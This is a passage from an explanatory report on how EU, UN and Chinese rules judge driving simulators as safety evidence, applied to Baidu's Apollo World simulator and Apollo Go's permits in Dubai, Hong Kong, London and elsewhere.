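*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation paragraph by paragraph. Manufacturers must explain how they chose their test scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. A safety case limited to traffic and weather would therefore leave out the kind of system failure that stopped about 100 cars in Wuhan. Manufacturers must also set coverage targets, and assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough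 of the conditions in which the car will operate.

Suppose Baidu distinguishes four kinds of weather, three of lighting, five road layouts and four levels of traffic, which makes 240 combinations. If it tests 150 on public roads and 20 on a track, simulation has to cover the remaining 70. These are probably the rarest combinations, such as heavy rain at night on a crowded roundabout, so Baidu would also have the fewest recordings of them to check the simulation against.

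The paragraphs Foretellix quotes call for coverage but do not rule out distance as additional evidence, so its conclusion that miles driven are not evidence goes further than they do. Baidu's 700,000-kilometre test still puts an upper limit on how often dangerous situations plausibly occur. But Baidu would have to show which conditions were included in that test and in Apollo World's 100,000 kilometres a day.

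Assessors can run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the simulator's scope and capability. An assessor might therefore use Apollo World to test the AI Driver, but would first need evidence that the simulator is accurate for those tests.

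### Tests with a real car

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area. Manufacturers can use simulation, track tests and road tests, but authorities may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone. They must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as these fit the conditions the vehicle will drive in. The tests include:

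- keeping in lane for at least five minutes;
- avoiding a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 kilometres an hour and a cyclist dummy at 15;
- following a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more;
- responding to vehicles that cut in at different speeds and distances;
- avoiding a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves;
- driving through roadworks marked with signs and cones.

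The car also has to avoid emergency braking for objects it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, distance and other parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to a known test.

A five-minute test at 50 kilometres an hour covers only about four kilometres, which is too short to measure a crash rate, but it can show whether a real car behaves as the manufacturer's simulations predict.

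Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, prepares to lift this limit for automated valet parking but leaves the rules on simulation unchanged.

### How authorities judge a simulator

The EU regulation calls its check on simulators a credibility assessment. It covers the virtual toolchain, meaning all the simulation tools a manufacturer uses to test the driving system. The result defines the conditions in which the simulator can support an approval. For example, an authority might accept the simulator for merging on dry roads but not for driving in snow.

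Manufacturers have to describe the changes in each simulator release, record the internal review that accepted it, and store every version that produced data for the approval. They must be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. They also have to document the training of those who validate the simulator and those who run the tests, because even a good simulator gives misleading results when used outside its limits.

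The manufacturer then sets out the purpose of the tests, the simulator's assumptions and limitations, and how much its results may differ from reality. A 20-centimetre error may not matter when testing whether the car stops at a red light, but it matters when the car passes a cyclist in a narrow street. How thorough the assessment must be depends on how badly a mistake could hurt people and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.

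The data used to check the simulator has to cover the functions it simulates. If engineers have compared simulated lidar with real lidar only in dry weather, they have no basis for trusting the simulated lidar in rain.

In verification, engineers look for errors inside the simulator. They check the code, estimate numerical errors and search for inputs that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. They also vary the simulator's parameters slightly to find which ones affect the results most, and calibrate those with particular care.

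Validation compares the simulator with the real world. Suitable measures include how often the car detects an object, its position and speed over time, and when it starts to brake. Another is time to collision, which for a car approaching an obstacle straight ahead is

time to collision = distance / closing speed

Suppose the manufacturer accepts a difference of up to 0.2 seconds between the simulator and the test track. On the track, the car starts braking when the time to collision with a dummy is 1.8 seconds, but in the simulator it starts at 2.1 seconds. The difference of 0.3 seconds exceeds the limit, so the simulator fails for this scene. At 50 kilometres an hour, the simulated car brakes about four metres earlier. Manufacturers can check the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together. The authority reviews the results and may run its own physical tests.

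Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty of the simulated results and adds a safety margin if necessary. If the car passes a simulated cyclist at 1.5 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.6 metres, the real distance could be as small as 0.9 metres. The simulated distance would have to be at least 1.6 metres to show that the car keeps at least one metre away.

Some drivers are more patient than others, so some uncertainty about how any one driver will behave remains however much data the manufacturer collects. More data can reduce uncertainty about how common impatient drivers are. Under the regulation, manufacturers should distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

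All this information goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the simulator. Similarly, the UN's draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document their simulators' limitations and uncertainties and to explain any differences between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by rFpro, which sells simulation software. An existing UN regulation on driver assistance also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

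### Applying the criteria to Apollo World

Baidu may have evidence that it has not published. The table compares the public information with what an authority would need under the EU criteria.

| Requirement | What Baidu has published | What an authority would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model's design, sensors and training stages | The conditions in which its results are valid |
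| Data | The number of frames and scenes | Evidence that the data covers each city and type of weather |
| Traffic accuracy | Collision rates and distance from recorded paths | A comparison of how often real and simulated drivers give way |
| Sensor accuracy | Video and lidar errors over ten seconds | Errors over whole trips and their effect on the AI Driver |
| Sensitivity | Collision rates at different levels of aggressiveness | The level that matches each city |
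| Uncertainty | No overall estimate | The spread of results and a suitable safety margin |
| Releases | No public archive | Stored versions, with the results each one produced |

The requirement for a description would be the easiest for Baidu to meet, since its technical report already contains much of the material. The accuracy figures are a useful start, but they cover only traffic and sensor data. An authority would also want to know whether the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one, and whether the AI Driver responds to generated sensor data as it does to real data.

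Baidu's experiment with aggressive drivers provides part of the sensitivity analysis. The aggressiveness setting strongly affects the collision rate, so Baidu would have to justify its choice with data from the city in question, because recordings from Wuhan would not show how aggressively people drive in London.

Apollo World would probably need a full credibility assessment because Baidu uses it both to train and to test the AI Driver.

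### When a simulator learns something new

In a conventional simulator, an engineer can change the friction of wet roads without affecting how pedestrians behave. The functions of a learned simulator are less separate, so if Baidu retrains Apollo World's traffic model on recordings from Dubai, the simulated drivers at a ramp in Shenzhen may also start to behave differently.

The EU regulation allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. After retraining, Baidu would first need to check that those results still hold, for example by running the same scenes in the old and new versions. Comparing only the totals could be misleading. If 1,000 scenes produced 11 collisions in each version, but only four scenes ended in a collision in both, the collision rate would be unchanged even though 14 scenes had different outcomes.

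Some of those differences may be due to chance, because Apollo World generates its sensor data from random noise. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to measure this variation and to make exact repeats possible. Baidu would need to store the random numbers along with the model version and settings. It might also have to control how its computers calculate, since tiny rounding differences can grow over a long simulation.

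It is also harder to measure progress if the AI Driver and Apollo World change at the same time. These invented figures show the number of failures in 1,000 scenes:

| | Old Apollo World | New Apollo World |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI Driver | 10 | 6 |
| New AI Driver | 8 | 5 |

Changing only the simulator reduces failures from ten to six. In the same simulator, the new AI Driver has only about a fifth fewer failures than the old one. If Baidu compared only the old AI Driver in the old simulator with the new AI Driver in the new simulator, failures would appear to have fallen by half. Baidu can separate the simulator's effect from the AI Driver's only if it keeps the old simulator working.

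Written instructions for changing the weather are also hard to validate. Manufacturers have to explore a simulator's inputs widely enough to find unrealistic behaviour, but nobody can test every possible instruction. For approval tests, Baidu could allow only a fixed list of weather settings and validate each one.

Authorities can also compare the simulator's predictions with what happens after approval. In the EU, manufacturers must report every year whether their vehicles perform as the earlier assessment indicated. They must also report without delay any collision that causes an injury or sets off an airbag. If the simulator predicted one such collision in ten million kilometres and the fleet had five over that distance, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, because five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the prediction were correct.

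### China's mandatory standard

In mainland China, the main rules are in GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory national standard specifically for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives its issue date as 30 July 2026, and Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The standard requires vehicle manufacturers to carry out simulation, track and road tests during development. According to a summary on the brokerage website Webull, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Assessors examine the manufacturer's safety processes and documents, and independent testing agencies then check the system itself, using separate recommended standards for track, road and simulation tests. Simulation therefore counts as safety evidence in China too, but Baidu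 could not rely on its own simulated results alone.

Neither Xinhua nor Webull mentions a minimum road-test distance, so the 700,000 kilometres appear to be Baidu's own requirement. Some local authorities do set testing thresholds. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, requires a minimum amount of testing before a company can start a paid pilot service, and Shenzhen's Pingshan district has thresholds for successive stages of testing.

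China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is also preparing non-mandatory guidance on end-to-end driving models. On 10 November, a national committee published drafts on developing these models and testing driving systems that use them. The public can comment until 10 December.

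China already has a voluntary standard on simulated tests for traffic rules, *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025), from the China Road Traffic Safety Association (中国道路交通安全协会). Many traffic rules are relatively easy to test in simulation. For example, the behaviour of simulated drivers affects whether a car stops at a red light much less than whether it merges safely. A mandatory standard on testing compliance with traffic rules entered public consultation in September 2026.

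### Apollo Go's approvals outside mainland China

Lucia lists six places outside the mainland where Apollo Go operates, tests or is preparing to expand. Each has its own permit system.

| Place | Apollo Go's activity | Main rules or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Paid driverless rides | 2023 law on autonomous vehicles; licences from the Roads and Transport Authority |
| Abu Dhabi | Testing or expansion | Permits from the Integrated Transport Centre |
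| Hong Kong | Driverless tests | 2024 regulation on autonomous vehicles; pilot licences from the Transport Department |
| London | Testing | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and existing rules for road trials |
| Switzerland | Testing or expansion | 2025 ordinance on automated driving |
| South Korea | Testing or expansion | Permits from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport |

None of these places is in the EU, so the EU regulation does not apply there directly. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea are parties to the treaty behind UN Regulation No. 185 and can apply that regulation once it is in force. A UN approval would cover the vehicle's automated driving system, but Apollo Go could still need local permission to carry passengers.

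Neither Lucia nor 魏 mentions any authority in the six places accepting simulated distance instead of road tests. 魏 reports that the driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island, which entered a new stage in July 2026, cover roundabouts, give-way junctions, and different times of day and levels of traffic. Baidu could use Apollo World to prepare the AI Driver for these conditions and for driving on the left, and to choose which situations to test most often on the real route.
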